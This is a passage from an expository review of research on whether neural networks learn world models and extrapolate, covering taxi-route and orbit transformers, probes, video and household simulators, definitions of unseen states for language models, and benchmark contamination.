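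Beckmann and colleagues also edited the model's activations mid-ride to change the taxi's represented position to another intersection next to its goal. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model's next turn was usually correct from the new position. The activations also represented the streets connecting intersections. When the researchers inserted the pattern for an intersection and then a legal turn, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew most in 77% of cases.

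Such a model can still make illegal turns because it fits patterns for more than 4,500 intersections into a space with a few hundred effective dimensions, so the patterns overlap. When the signal for the taxi's true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the model outputs a turn that is legal only at that other intersection.

The signal weakens most sharply in rides unlike those in training. Training rides typically start 9 moves from their goal, while the random pairs used for the reconstructed map are typically 32 moves apart. States at least 60 moves into a ride and still at least 20 moves from the goal make up 0.1% of states in ordinary rides and 5.4% in the test. The model lost track of its position when the test took it into states that were very rare in training.

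Beckmann and colleagues also question what the compression score measures. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined, including 94 that failed, the activations after both routes matched the correct shared intersection. When they kept the routes and moved the goal farther away, compression fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the model still located the taxi correctly after both routes in nearly every case. The score apparently reflects how difficult the rest of the ride is, as well as whether the model recognises that two routes lead to the same place.

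The researchers tested their explanation of the illegal turns by strengthening the signal for the correct position after every move. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, the share of successful detour rides from 63% to 72%, and compression from 0.52 to 0.69. The improvement supports their explanation, but more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed.

Their method did not find a good internal map in the two models trained on shortest routes. It reliably located only 13% of intersections in one and 17% in the other, and recovered fewer than a quarter of the street connections, which is consistent with the models' poor behaviour.

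### Learning from a few labelled examples

A model can continue familiar sequences well without using the states behind them for other tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) devised a test for this, the inductive bias probe. They give a trained model a small new task and examine how it generalises from the examples.

Suppose a marker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions, and each instruction moves it right, moves it left or leaves it where it is. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2. The experimenter randomly assigns each position a label of 0 or 1, trains the model further on 100 labelled sequences, and asks for the labels of other sequences. If position 2 was not among the examples, its label could be either 0 or 1. But a model that relies on position should give both sequences the same label. The experimenter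 repeats this with 100 sets of labels and calculates two quantities:

- respecting state = P(same answer | same state)
- distinguishing state = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A model that always answers "0" scores perfectly on respecting state but 0 on distinguishing states. They applied the probe to this line, which they call a lattice, and to Othello, a two-player game of placing tiles on an eight-by-eight board. Every trained network predicted legal next moves more than 99% of the time in both worlds. The table compares transformers with an LSTM and Mamba-2, two designs that carry a running memory from step to step. The "untrained" networks learned the labelling task without first learning to predict moves.

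| Network | Lattice: respects state | Lattice: distinguishes state | Othello: respects state | Othello: distinguishes state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, trained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

On Othello, training on 20 million games did not improve the transformer's first score and lowered its second. The games still taught it something useful about the board. When the researchers trained it to determine which colour had more tiles, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a transformer that had the same training but had not learned from games.

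Vafa and colleagues conclude that networks with better probe scores learn such tasks better, citing correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, but they print the correlations without signs. Recomputing the accuracy correlations from the published scores gives values of almost the same size, but negative (−0.48, −0.65 and −0.96), so better combined scores went with lower accuracy across the ten networks. One untrained network with an extreme score accounts for much of this, but even without that network the correlation is negative for the tile-counting task. The Othello results are therefore weak evidence that the probe predicts how well a model will use what it has learned.

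The probe showed that the networks tended to treat two different Othello boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often put tiles in the wrong places but still got the set of legal moves right. This is a natural shortcut for a system trained only to predict the next move.

The taxi model shows the same tendency. Its patterns are similar for intersections that allow the same turns, yet Beckmann and colleagues could tell nearly all of these intersections apart. They think the similarity even protects the model, since confusing two such intersections does not immediately cause an illegal turn. A model can therefore tend to group states by their next moves and still have a detailed map.

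### Orbits and the law of gravity

In the best-known use of the probe, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position. In solar systems that were not in its training data, the transformer's mean squared error a hundred steps ahead was about a thousandth of what one would get by repeating the last known position.

Newton's laws determine a planet's motion from the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. When the researchers gave the transformer small new tasks based on these quantities, it made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states. They also used a few known values to train it to predict the gravitational force on a planet. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For each of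 five samples of solar systems, the researchers used a program to search for a formula that fit the predicted forces. They got five different formulas, among them F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include the distance.

The program has to return some formula, so a strange one probably means that the transformer's predictions followed no simple law, rather than that the transformer had learned the formula as a law. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from all five samples when applied to a simple method that looks up the most similar known states. But that method received the true masses and distances, while the transformer had to infer what it could from positions.

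A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, so no model could infer it from a record of positions. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two known forces from each test system in the training examples, so that only the distance varied among the remaining questions. In another version, they used pairs of bodies with similar masses. The transformer still did badly, so the missing mass probably does not explain the failure.

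A smaller test gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and asked for the force at the rest. Most of the answers were poor, although the models could have written down Newton's law if asked. The prompt described the values only as "outcomes", so the models also had to recognise that they were forces. The models may have had trouble noticing which knowledge was relevant, like the people who failed to apply the story of the general to the tumour.

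### Ellipses or forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why the transformer failed. The first cause it proposes is the way the transformer received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so at the start of training neighbouring bins were no more related than distant ones. Even after training, the network's internal representation of a circular orbit was four blurred clouds. A network without accurate distances is unlikely to find a law that depends on distance.

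Liu and colleagues trained transformers directly on numerical coordinates. Small errors built up until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away, but adding random noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this. They then varied how many past positions the network could use and examined its activations with a probe, a small model trained to predict a given fact from another model's activations. R² measures how well the probe's predictions match the true values, with 1 for a perfect match.

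| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with 100 positions appears to fit an ellipse, as Kepler did, while the one with two positions appears to work with forces, as Newton did. Although an ellipse is the less fundamental description, the network with 100 positions predicted more accurately, because a long record helps to average out noise.

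The evidence for forces is a little weaker than an R² of 0.999 suggests. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)².

Rearranging this gives the acceleration as a simple combination of the two inputs and the correct output. A probe can therefore find the components of the force in any network that predicts accurately enough from two positions, however the network arrives at its prediction. The probe's success in reading the overall strength of the force is somewhat better evidence, because that strength is not a simple sum of the same quantities.

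Restricting the network to two positions would also not have been enough in the original study by Vafa and colleagues, where the stars' masses varied by a factor of ten. Liu and colleagues gave every star the same mass. Two positions show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how strongly its star pulls on it, so a network would need at least three when the masses vary. In each case, the designers have to know something about the answer to choose the restriction. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit on their probes, which can find only what the researcher thinks to look for.

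They speculate that a network based on forces would handle radically new situations and one based on ellipses would not. A sudden push to a planet would be a good test, because the planet would then follow a new ellipse. The force-based network uses only two positions, so it should soon predict correctly, while the ellipse-based network would still have up to 98 positions from the old orbit in its record. Ordinary orbits, even new ones, are a much weaker test of the difference.

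### Moving shapes in video

In 2024, Bingyi Kang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with video models. They generated simple animations of shapes that moved and collided according to the laws of mechanics, and trained models to continue them from the first few frames. Because they controlled the simulator, they could separate three kinds of test case.

The models did almost perfectly on new cases from within the training range. They improved on new combinations of familiar objects when training was more varied. When the number of scene templates rose from 6 to 60, the share of visibly abnormal videos fell from 67% to 10%. The models failed on speeds and sizes outside the training range, and more data and larger models did not solve the problem.

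Kang and colleagues trained a model on fast balls moving in either direction, then tested it with a slow ball moving to the right. In the model's predictions, the ball sometimes turned round. They concluded that the model was imitating the most similar training example instead of applying a law, and that colour affected the match more than size, speed or shape did.

These models were small, and video generation has improved a great deal since. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that the company's Veo 3 model could perform many visual tasks it was not specifically trained to do, such as solving simple mazes. This counts against any general claim that video models can only copy. But the company has not published a list of Veo 3's training videos, so outsiders cannot sort its successes into the three kinds that Kang and colleagues distinguished.

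### Homes described in text

Unlike the taxi and orbit models, which were trained from scratch, the models that Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained to act as simulators had already learned from large amounts of text. One of the simulated worlds is ALFWorld, a set of households described in words. An agent does chores by typing commands such as "open the drawer", and the simulator describes what happens. Li and colleagues collected 40,000 records of the language model GPT-4o acting as the agent, and trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to produce the simulator's replies. Qwen's replies matched the real ones exactly 99.9% of the time, compared with 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had only three examples in its prompt.

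The researchers then tested Qwen on homes with room types or layouts that were absent from training. They had seven agents do chores in the homes Qwen simulated, then replayed the agents' commands in ALFWorld. On average, the replayed commands completed 54.6% of the tasks, compared with 56.6% when the agents worked directly in ALFWorld. The gap was similar in familiar homes (59.2% and 61.5%). Li and colleagues infer that the model had learned how households change in general rather than memorising particular ones.

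The model received a full description of each new home at the start, including things the agent could not see, so it did not have to predict the layout. It only had to predict what opening, taking and moving things would do, and these rules were the same as in training. Task success is a coarse measure, because an agent can finish a chore even if some of the model's replies were wrong.

Results from WebShop, a simulated online shop, support this explanation. The model had to invent the shop's search results, and commands planned inside the model worked about two thirds as often as those planned in the shop itself. When the researchers supplied real search results at the start, this ratio rose from 56% to nearly 100% for GPT-4o, which suggests that it could work out the consequences of a state much better than it could guess the state.

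Models could do worse with unfamiliar behaviour even in familiar worlds. In SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, Li and colleagues trained one model on 4,000 records of GPT-4o and another on 1,000 records from each of four agents. They tested both with GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent that was in neither set. Its ratio of replayed to direct successes was 0.49 with the first model and 0.81 with the second. GPT-4o-mini rarely succeeds in this world, so these figures rest on few tasks. Still, it makes sense that a model trained only on a competent agent would predict the results of clumsy actions poorly.

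### Coverage, design and the question asked

The largest differences in these experiments come from the training data. In the taxi study, the model trained on random walks was far better than the one trained on shortest routes, and Vafa and colleagues found a similar difference in Othello. A transformer trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression, and one trained on randomly generated games scored 0.98. When random detours replaced a tenth of the moves, the championship model produced valid games 5% of the time and the random-game model 97%. Expert players and efficient drivers visit a small part of the state space, and many different rules fit what they do there.

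The design of the network matters less consistently. On the lattice, LSTMs and other networks with a running memory used the state better than transformers did, which makes sense because tracking a position means updating it at each step. On Othello they had no clear advantage. Among taxi models trained on random walks, a narrower one with 384 numbers per layer completed 78% of detour rides, compared with 63% for the original, which has 1,600. The original completed fewer rides because it lost its place more often, even though Beckmann and colleagues recovered more of the street connections from it (89% against 82%).

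Changing what the network learns to predict can also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes training a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. In the comparison by Beckmann and colleagues, this raised the share of recovered street connections from 82% to 95%, but the share of successful detour rides only from 77.5% to 78.5%. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression on the taxi data when a network learns to predict several turns at once. The paper's additional method also made rides more robust to detours, but only at a detour rate of 1%.

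If a tester asks only one question, the same model can pass or fail depending on which question it is. The orbit model predicts positions very well but forces badly. The random-walk taxi model finds legal turns almost everywhere but can go off course on long rides.

Coverage also complicates comparisons between models. For a model trained on shortest routes, a single detour tests extrapolation, because it leads to a kind of ride that the training data did not contain. The same detour is close to a test on held-out data for a model trained on random walks, where wandering off course is normal. The random-walk model has a better map, as its activations confirm, but its success with occasional detours is not evidence that it extrapolates better. Testing that requires states that are unusual even for a model whose training data covers nearly everything, such as those deep into a ride and far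 from the goal. In those states, the random-walk model also begins to fail.

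## What counts as an unseen state for a language model

Researchers who trained models on taxi rides and orbits could list the possible states and check which ones were missing from the training data. Nobody can do that for a language model trained on a large part of the internet. A contributor to an online discussion illustrated the difficulty with a made-up word, "fnurzle". In the prompt, a fnurzle was a pink, round, noisy, corrugated and sparkly glass object 2.5 inches across, and the question was what would happen if someone in a living room let go of one. The model replied that it would probably shatter, perhaps noisily, and that the pieces might scatter or roll, depending on the floor.

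Almost certainly, nobody had written this question before, so the model gave a sensible answer to an unseen question. The word and the list of properties were new, but the event was ordinary, since people have written a great deal about dropping glass. Whether the model extrapolated depends on whether the word, the list of properties or the event counts as the state.

Unseen states are easier to identify for simpler predictors. A cat, for example, is new to a classifier trained only on pictures of dogs. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and single characters from a fixed list, so it never receives a wholly new symbol. Even an invented word such as "fnurzle" can be spelled with tokens from the list. Every prompt is therefore an arrangement of familiar parts, and a tester has to decide which new arrangements count as unseen states.

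### Convex hulls and curved surfaces

The difficulty arises even for pictures, which already come as lists of numbers. The most exact definition of interpolation is the one that uses the convex hull, the shape without dents around the training points. A new point x lies inside the hull of the points x₁ to x_N if

x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N,

where none of the weights w is negative and they add up to 1. In other words, x is an average of training points in which some may count more than others.

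*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points distributed uniformly in a d-dimensional ball. With fewer than 2^(d/2)/d training points, the chance that a new point falls inside their convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages, approaches zero as d grows. For 100 dimensions, that threshold is about 11 trillion points. The intuition, given in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), is that most of the volume of a high-dimensional object is close to its boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, 99.4% of the volume lies in the outermost 5% of the radius. A new point therefore tends to lie too far out to be an average of the training points.

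Real images behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues took a network trained on a million photographs, which turns each photograph into 512 numbers. When they used only 10 of those numbers, 90% of the test photographs fell inside the hull of the training photographs. The share dropped to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. The network correctly classifies many photographs that fall outside the hull, so being outside it is weak evidence of whether a prediction will be right. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the field needs a better geometric definition of extrapolation.

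The usual reply, which Chollet favours, is to measure along the lower-dimensional surface of natural data, called a manifold. Suppose the training points are the 60 minute marks on the rim of a clock face, and the new point is on the rim halfway between two marks. Measured along the rim, the new point is between them. But it lies outside the hull of the marks by about 0.14% of the radius, because the hull is a polygon whose straight sides cut inside the rim. Balestriero and colleagues found that even a very simple curve can have this problem, because their definition depends on the number of dimensions of the smallest flat space that contains the whole curve.

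Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tested the reply on networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. He trained a second network to compress the 128 numbers in the last layer before the answer into a few, and to reconstruct the originals from those. Four or eight numbers were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy, and in this smaller space nearly all test images lay inside the hull. In a 16-dimensional version about half did, so he could compare images inside and outside. Being close to a training image affected accuracy much more than being inside the hull. An image inside the hull but far from every training image was more likely to be misclassified than one just outside it with a close neighbour.

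His result depends on squeezing the data into fewer dimensions, however, which can hide extrapolation. Balestriero and colleagues took the corners of an eight-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the hull of the others, and flattened them into two dimensions with eight standard methods. The resulting pictures no longer showed that every corner lay outside the hull of the others. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) also objects that a prediction outside the hull is still extrapolation even if the distance is negligible. That is correct by definition, but it makes the definition less useful for testing understanding, since a photograph barely outside the hull poses little challenge.

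*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) adds a distinction missing from the argument about hulls, between predicting farther in a direction in which the training data already vary and predicting in a direction in which they do not vary at all. If every training fall took place on Earth and lasted at most five seconds, a ten-second fall on Earth is an example of the first and a fall on the Moon is an example of the second. The paper's term for the second is hyperpolation. When the data lie on a curved surface, hyperpolation means predicting at points off that surface. Freeborn expects networks to do this poorly even where they predict well along the surface.

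All of these measures are harder to apply to text because text has no natural coordinates. Token 5,000 is not between tokens 4,999 and 5,001 in any useful sense. A tester can replace each token with a list of numbers, but if each list has 1,000 entries, a 50-token question becomes a point in 50,000 dimensions. Nearly every question then lies outside the convex hull of the training data, including questions that differ from a training text by only a comma. A tester can instead specify directly what must be new in a question.

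### New words

The simplest way to define the state is as the exact string of tokens the model has received. Counting unseen strings is then uninformative, because almost all long strings are new. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of 20 tokens, while a training set of ten trillion tokens contains at most 10¹³ of them. Researchers therefore look at n-grams, which are short runs of n words.

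McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues applied this measure to text written by four models, the largest of which was GPT-2, in *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (2023). They counted a run of words as copied if it appeared in the training data or earlier in the same text, including the prompt, and compared the models with people writing the same kind of text. For three models trained on Wikipedia articles, 2% to 3% of two-word runs were new, compared with 6% in the human text. Most runs of five or more words were new for every model, and runs longer than six words were new more often in the models' text than in the human text. But GPT-2 also copied some passages of more than 1,000 words.

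Such measurements show that language models do more than repeat stored text. They cover text that models write, but a tester can count the new runs of words in a question the same way. In the fnurzle question, "let it go" is familiar, any run containing "fnurzle" was probably new when the contributor posted it, and the whole question was surely new.

Whether a text counts as unseen depends heavily on n, the number of words in each run checked against the training data. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used runs of four to six words, because nearly all shorter runs appear in the training data and nearly all longer ones don't. Even within that range, the share of unseen runs rises sharply with length. In human-written solutions to puzzles about using everyday objects in unusual ways, 36% of four-word runs, 60% of five-word runs and 80% of six-word runs were missing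 from one large training corpus. With another corpus, the figures were 48%, 75% and about 90%.

A deeper fault is that strings can change without anything important changing. Making the fnurzle 2.6 inches wide creates new runs of words but should not affect the answer. A translation or paraphrase of a training passage can be entirely new by this measure. Conversely, adding "not" to a familiar sentence changes only a few runs but can reverse what happens. McCoy and colleagues also looked for new sentence structures, and found that 83% of one model's sentences had a structure found in no training sentence. But they stress that their main analyses concern the form of the text, not its meaning. GPT-2's new text was usually grammatical but fairly often contradicted itself or made some other error of meaning.

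### New meanings

A natural improvement is to ask whether the training data contain anything with a similar meaning. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Un-Attributability*, do this for SmolLM and SmolLM2, small language models with public training data. Their method has four steps:

- Divide the whole training corpus into passages of up to 512 tokens, and convert each into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
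- Convert the model's output in the same way and find the 100 closest passages.
- Compare these with the output more finely, in pieces of a chosen length, and record the similarity of the best match.
- Divide by the corresponding figure for human-written text that was not in the corpus. A ratio below 1 means that the output is more novel than the human text.

The researchers found that models draw on their training data over much longer stretches than word matching had suggested. Given the first 1,000 tokens of a human document, SmolLM wrote a continuation about as novel as the human one, while SmolLM2's was slightly less novel. Both models wrote less novel text without a document to continue, so some of the novelty in a model's answer may come from the person who wrote the prompt.

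By this standard, the fnurzle is much less new. A pink, sparkly, ribbed glass ball 2.5 inches across is close to a Christmas ornament, and passages about broken ornaments would probably be among the best matches. The measure also handles the change to 2.6 inches correctly.

Its weakness is that similarity of meaning is a matter of degree, and the degree that matters depends on the question. "She let go of the glass ball" and "She almost let go of the glass ball" describe the same scene and would probably have similar embeddings, but the ball breaks only in the first. A low similarity may also mean either that the search missed the right passage or that the output is nonsense, which resembles nothing in the corpus. Davydov and colleagues guard against nonsense in their benchmark tests by keeping only answers that are correct or, for rewriting tasks, close enough to a reference. On a set of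 factual questions, most of the models' correct answers were more novel than the human reference answers, which suggests that even small models can word a correct answer in a new way.

### New situations

By analogy with falling objects, the state could also be the situation that the text describes. For the fnurzle, the relevant facts include what it is made of, how heavy it is, how high the hand is and what the floor is like. A tester could write down these variables for the question and for passages in the training data, and call the situation unseen if no passage has the same combination.

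Most texts leave out some of the variables. The fnurzle question mentions neither the height nor the floor, and a thick carpet could save a small glass ball that a stone floor would break. The question therefore fits many possible states, and the model's remark about the floor was a reasonable way to handle this. A complete description would also contain irrelevant facts, such as the fnurzle's colour, so somebody has to decide which facts matter.

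*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) makes this separation for systems that sort texts under labels. It divides the features of a text into background features, whose distribution is the same for every label, and semantic features, whose distribution is not. In symbols, if b stands for the background features, s for the semantic features and y for the label,

p(b | y) = p(b) and p(s | y) ≠ p(s).

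Book reviews are a background shift for a system trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, because "movie" becomes "book" but "beautifully" is still praise. A request for meal vouchers is a semantic shift for a system that books flights, because the system was never trained to recognise that kind of request. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) makes a similar division for images and separates changes of background or camera from new classes of object.

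The 2021 experiments show why the distinction matters for an extrapolation test. The researchers trained a classifier on film reviews and tested it on reviews of local businesses. A separate language model, used to measure how improbable each text was, distinguished the business reviews from film reviews almost perfectly, scoring 98.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing. Yet the classifier was right on 94.4% of the business reviews, compared with 93.8% of new film reviews. The business reviews were very unfamiliar by the language model's measure, but almost nothing the classifier relied on had changed.

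Measuring improbability can also miss real changes. In one set of examples, the experimenters altered a sentence to include the opposite of a word in the original, and the system had to identify the contradiction. The detector scored 4.5, meaning it nearly always rated these examples as less unusual than ordinary ones. The two sentences shared so many words that the second was easy to predict. For the same reason, a prompt that repeats "transom" 1,700 times looks bizarre to a person, but each new "transom" is highly predictable after the first few.

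The division into background and semantic features works for a classifier because its labels are fixed. A general language model has no fixed labels, and any feature of a text may matter to some continuation. A fnurzle's colour, for example, is background if the question is whether the fnurzle will break, but semantic if the question is whether its owner will see it on a pink carpet. A tester can therefore judge whether a situation is new in the features that matter only after choosing a question.

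### New tasks and new computations

People often credit language models with doing tasks that were not in their training data. One can therefore treat the task as the state, and count a test as new if the model never saw that kind of request with an answer. The fnurzle question combines two familiar tasks, using a newly defined term and predicting what happens to a dropped object. Dictionaries, mathematics books and board-game rules define terms and then use them, and children's science books ask what happens to dropped objects. The combination may be rare, but it is not clear that combining two tasks makes a new one.

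This approach has no agreed way to count tasks. Adding numbers can count as one task, or adding seven-digit numbers can count as a task of its own. Depending on how narrowly tasks are defined, the share that is new to a model trained on most of the internet ranges from hardly any to nearly all. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* leaves out changes of task, on the grounds that people usually know what a system is for. That is reasonable for a review classifier but not for a chatbot, which people use for anything they can put into words. Experimenters can avoid part of the problem by breaking a rule that the model must have learned in training, such as the order of the alphabet.

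A more demanding candidate is the computation that a correct answer requires. A question is then new if no training example required the same steps, or as many of them. Sarrof and colleagues' work on plans uses this kind of novelty, since a longer plan requires the checker to track more actions. In the fnurzle example, the model has to connect the made-up word to its definition, pick out "glass" and recall what happens to dropped glass. A tester can make this harder by defining ten made-up words, each in terms of the one before, so that only the first definition mentions glass. The situation is still a glass ball falling on a floor, but the model needs ten steps to work that out.

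Systems can answer the same question in different ways. One might follow every definition in the prompt, while another might detect "glass" and "let go" anywhere in it and write about broken pieces. For the second system, ten definitions are no harder than one. Whether a computation is new therefore depends on the model's method, which the tester doesn't know. Changing the prompt can help reveal it. For example, the tester can replace "glass" with "rubber" in the definition and mention an unrelated glass table elsewhere. If the model still predicts broken pieces, it was probably using the shortcut.

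The candidate definitions can classify even small changes to the same question differently. The classifications in the table are plausible guesses, since they depend on the training data and on where one sets the cutoff between seen and unseen.

| Version of the question | Words | Meaning | Situation | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original | New | Near passages on broken glass ornaments | Familiar | Familiar |
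| The same, but the fnurzle is 2.6 inches wide | New where the number appears | Unchanged | Familiar | Unchanged |
| Ten made-up words, each defined by the one before | New | Unclear | Familiar | Longer, if the model follows the definitions |
| The holder is strapped to the floor of a lift that accelerates downwards at 12 m/s² | New | Near physics problems about lifts | Rare | Requires comparing two accelerations |

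In the last case, the lift accelerates downward faster than a falling object, which accelerates at only 9.81 m/s², so the fnurzle hits the ceiling. This question would be a better test of whether a model understands falling than another made-up word.

### New internal states

A tester can examine the model's internal activations instead of classifying the question. The state would then be the pattern of activations, and a prompt would be new if its pattern is far from those the training texts produce. Researchers can measure this distance, as Bonnasse-Gahot did for images, if they have access to the activations and the training data. The fnurzle question would probably produce patterns close to those for other questions about dropped objects. Random-looking strings of symbols designed to disrupt a model may produce patterns much farther from the training ones.

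This measure removes the need to decide which words matter, because the model's activations show which differences it represents. But those may not be the differences that matter. Suppose a network predicts falls from weight and height alone and has learned only from compact objects. A feather and a tiny steel ball of the same weight, dropped from the same height, produce the same activations. The measure therefore counts the feather as familiar, but the network predicts its fall badly because it doesn't represent what is new about it.

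The opposite error, which is at least as serious for the extrapolation test, is to count successful extrapolation as interpolation. Bonnasse-Gahot found that better classifiers represent images in fewer dimensions, and he attributes their success to placing new images close to familiar ones. A model that understands falling might likewise represent a fall on the Moon as an ordinary fall with a different value for gravity. Its activations would then lie near familiar patterns, and its prediction would count as interpolation. If an unseen state is defined by distance inside the model, the better a model grasps what an unfamiliar case shares with familiar ones, the less it counts as extrapolating, which makes success at extrapolation nearly impossible. Internal distance may still be useful for warning that a prediction is unreliable.

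### What the model has already seen

Even with a definition of an unseen state, a tester has to know what was in the training data. McCoy and colleagues chose GPT-2 because no model with a larger training set was open to them. Padmakumar and colleagues used OLMo and Pythia, and Davydov and colleagues used the SmolLM models, for similar reasons. The developers of the strongest commercial models do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot search it. Keyon Vafa was making a reasonable guess when he assumed that no training text explains how to stack a marble, a beach ball and a stove pot on grass.

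Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in the training data. Developers usually look for it by searching for shared strings of words, which misses paraphrases. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched by meaning through all the data from the later stages of training the language model Olmo 3. They also trained models on reworded test questions, some natural and some generated for the purpose. This raised the models' scores on other questions from the same benchmark, which had no such duplicates in the training data, but not on related benchmarks. Training on texts that were only similar in topic did not produce the gain. At realistic rates of contamination, the paraphrases helped with these other questions about as much as exact copies did, or more.

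These results weaken a common defence of benchmark scores, which is that the training data contained neither the test question nor anything with the same meaning. Even when that is true, the model can have an advantage on the question because it was trained on rewordings of similar questions from the same benchmark. That training can teach it patterns that fit this benchmark but do not carry over even to related ones.

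Contamination has also affected SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known tests of programming, in which models must fix reported faults in real software. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the benchmark's 500 problems come from 12 open-source projects, whose code and corrections are public. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described the benchmark as increasingly contaminated and recommended another. After the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed, to find out whether the failures came from the models or from the benchmark. It found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions.

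The two faults can reinforce each other. If a test accepts only one of several correct solutions, a model that has seen the official fix has an advantage over one that works out its own. A model may then pass because it remembers the fix, or fail because its solution is correct but different. OpenAI compares contamination to giving students the questions and answers before an exam, which can help them even if they don't memorize the answers. Replacing the benchmark does not necessarily solve the problem. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended, were broken.

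Synthetic data, which a computer generates for training, makes it even harder to know what a model has seen. A developer can produce a million questions that each define a made-up word and ask about it. A model trained on them may have trained extensively on the task without ever encountering the word "fnurzle". Published tests can also end up in training data. The fnurzle question is now on the internet, so testing a recent model with it would require at least a different word and different physics. Events that happen after training ends are safer test material because no training text could have reported their outcome, though they can still closely resemble earlier events.

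A model may also receive information about a state during the test, even if that state was absent from its training. The fnurzle prompt contains the definition, without which the question would have no answer. A correct answer shows that the model can use a description it has just read, much as Li and colleagues' simulator could predict what happens in a new home given a description of it. If the model can search the web, it may find the answer itself. A tester who wants to know what the model has learned should switch off the search tool or record what it finds, and report what the prompt supplied.

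### Domains that nobody can list

These obstacles are practical, and an open model with a fully searchable training set would remove some of them. The biologist Stuart Kauffman, the computer scientist Andrea Roli and the philosopher Johannes Jaeger make the stronger claim that nobody could write down the state space of some domains in advance. They base this on affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that a situation presents to a living thing with goals. An engine block, for instance, can serve as part of an engine, the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight or a tool for cracking coconuts.

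Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance. The uses depend on who is using the object, what they want and what else is available, and all of these change together. In their view, an algorithm can only process what its designers' description of the world contains, so it cannot find uses outside that description. They conclude that organisms can exploit new affordances but algorithms can't. Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The world is not a theorem*, make a stronger mathematical argument. They claim that set theory does not apply to affordances and that a mathematical theory of the evolution of living things is therefore impossible.

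In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that organisms differ from algorithms because they make and maintain themselves. This gives organisms goals of their own, while an algorithm exists in a computational environment that others have set up.

If this view of affordances is right, some unseen states are missing from the known set of possible states as well as from the data. Evolution provides examples that are hard to describe any other way. Feathers probably kept animals warm before they helped any to fly, and a list of the ways feathers mattered to those early animals would not have included lift. The theorems about agents and world models discussed earlier do not cover such cases, because they assume a fixed set of variables or states.

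The step from "nobody can list the uses" to "no algorithm can find them" is much weaker. Nobody can list all English sentences either, but a short program can produce sentences that no one has written. A program that simulates how objects move could try thousands of arrangements and find that a fnurzle on a door handle makes a noise when the door opens, even though nobody had listed "burglar alarm" as a use. Roli and colleagues could correctly reply that the programmer had to decide to simulate sound, but the programmer did not have to foresee the alarm. The program needs a description of how things behave, which is far shorter than a list of their uses.

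One can also object that a new use does not require a new physical state. The positions and properties of the atoms in a feather determine whether it produces lift, even if no animal can fly. On this view, the state space always existed, and people lacked only a convenient description of it. This answers the claim that the space does not exist, but it does not help a tester much, because a tester cannot write a test in terms of atoms.

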